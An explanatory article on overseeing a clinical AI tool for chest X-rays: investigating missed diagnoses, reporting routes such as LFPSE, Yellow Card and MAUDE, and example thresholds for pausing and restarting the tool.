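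When a reviewer accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one, the harm can be the same, but the remedies differ. Hospitals might respond to the first error by changing the threshold or shortening the reading list, and to the second by reducing false alarms or improving training.

Staff cannot file a report every time they correct the tool. Department A's reviewers catch 130 errors in 10,000 scans, and having to write up each one would discourage them from disagreeing with the tool. The system can record routine corrections automatically, and staff can report errors that could have caused serious harm or are of a kind they have not seen before.

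### Investigating what happened

Suppose a woman returns with lung cancer eight months after the tool and a radiologist cleared her X-ray. The investigator first has to preserve the evidence, because the maker may since have updated the software. When the output materially affects care, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system and version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation. The aim is to let investigators reconstruct the event without making clinicians write defensive notes about everything.

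The investigator then runs the original image through the same version of the tool. If the tool marks the tumour this time, the image may have been incomplete when the tool first received it, or the mark may never have reached the screen. If the tool misses the tumour again, the maker needs to know. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that includes an example from radiology, lists tools for replaying cases, alongside logs of AI outputs and clinicians' responses.

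Judging the radiologist is harder, because anyone who knows where the tumour is can easily see it. A fairer test is to mix the X-ray with 20 others and give them to several colleagues, with the same AI output and time per X-ray as the radiologist had. If most of them also miss the tumour, retraining one radiologist will not prevent similar misses.

The hospital then has to look for other patients whom the same fault may have affected. If the fault began with an update on March 3, staff can search the log for every scan that version cleared and re-read those most like the woman's. The hospital should tell her what happened, including the part that AI played. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a framework for clinical AI that includes incident investigation, communication with patients and a route to redress.

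### Where the report should go

A hospital's own investigation cannot show whether the same tool is failing elsewhere. In England, staff report anything that harmed a patient, or could have, through their trust's system to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). In Britain, problems with medical devices should also go to the regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. In the US, the FDA keeps a public database of device reports called MAUDE.

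On September 17, 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance recommends treating AI-related harm and near misses as patient safety events. Hospitals would record them internally and send confidential reports to an independent body, such as a federally listed Patient Safety Organization, which would share the lessons without identifying the hospital.

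| | LFPSE | Yellow Card and MAUDE | US guidance of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any patient safety event | Problems with medical devices, including software | Safety events involving AI, whether or not it is a device |
| Who reports | Healthcare staff | Makers, hospitals, clinicians and patients | Hospitals |
| Compulsory? | For the most serious events | For makers, and for US hospitals after a device-related death or serious injury | No |
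| Main weakness for AI | Staff may not recognise that AI was involved | Leaves out chat tools that are not devices | Hospitals can choose not to report |

Device databases capture software faults better than failures of human checking. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 FDA reports about machine-learning devices. Problems with the device accounted for 93% and problems with how people used it for 7%, but the use problems were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. A clinician who accepts a wrong output may see it as a personal mistake and not think to report the device.

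None of these reporting routes can give an error rate, because reports do not include the number of times hospitals used the tool correctly. A rise in reports might mean that the tool has become more dangerous, that more hospitals have bought it, or that staff have become better at reporting. The reports are useful because they can show that several hospitals have seen the same unusual failure.

Confidential reporting may encourage hospitals to be frank, and it makes sense when they would otherwise report nothing. But it prevents other hospitals with the same tool from contacting the one that found the fault, and patients from learning where it happened. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation proposes national safety monitoring so that everyone affected hears quickly about AI-related risks and harm. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault should tell the manufacturer and the regulator at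 once and file the confidential report later.

The US guidance also recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and setting up a way for makers to warn hospitals about updates. Its list of monitoring tasks includes regular testing, a dashboard and a process for reporting errors, but not measuring how often clinicians catch those errors. In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification covers an organisation's governance, not individual AI products, so a certified hospital may still be using a poor product.

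### When to pause the tool

Researchers agree that hospitals should set limits in advance, but not on what those limits should be. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or performance goes outside predefined limits, but gives no numbers for those limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists which measures should trigger action as an open research question.

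A hospital cannot wait for that research, so it has to choose its own limits and record the reasons. The table gives example limits, which no regulator requires, for the chest X-ray tool that normally flags 10% of 400 scans a week. In this example, the hospital tolerates uncaught errors in at most 1% of scans, counting only errors that could change a patient's care, and wants reviewers to catch at least 60% of the errors in its test set.

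| Signal | Investigate | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans flagged in a week | Below 7% or above 13% | Below 5.5% or above 14.5%, unless staff can explain it the same day |
| Result attached to the wrong patient | – | One confirmed case |
| Update or new scanner | Every one, before use | If it is already in use without a local test |
| Serious harm in which the tool may have played a part | One case | One case, if the same fault could recur |
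| Uncaught errors in a random audit of 500 scans | 6 or more | 11 or more |
| Errors caught among 100 test cases with wrong outputs | Fewer than 60 | 50 or fewer |

The limits for the audit and test cases allow for chance. If 1% of scans had uncaught errors, an audit of 500 would find five on average and rarely 11. In Department B, where the rate is 3.7%, it would find about 18 on average, so the department would almost certainly have to pause. The gap between the two columns keeps the hospital from switching off a useful tool because of one unlucky sample.

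The hospital should respond to a fall in the number of flags as quickly as to a rise. Reviewers will complain about extra flags, but they are less likely to report that a tool has stopped marking tumours, because their worklist gets easier. The hospital should also act before a statistical limit is reached if a clinician can see that something is wrong, such as a series of marks outside the patient's body.

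Pausing the tool is usually simple when it only marks scans that a radiologist reads anyway, but a service that has replaced its second readers with the tool has to bring them back. If only one scanner is affected, the hospital can stop using the tool on that machine and keep it running on the others.

When reviewers fall below the limit but the tool is working normally, the hospital can switch the tool off or try to improve the review. Shorter reading lists or a second reader for high-risk scans may restore the check while patients still benefit from the tool. If the next round of test cases shows no improvement, the hospital should stop counting human review as a safeguard and decide whether the tool is safe enough without it.

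The hospital's oversight group should decide when to restart the tool, because one person facing a growing queue might restart it too soon. Before the tool returns, the group should know what went wrong and see the corrected version handle the scans that exposed the fault. The tool should then run in shadow mode for about 400 scans, a week's work in this example, and the share of scans it flags should be back within the normal range.
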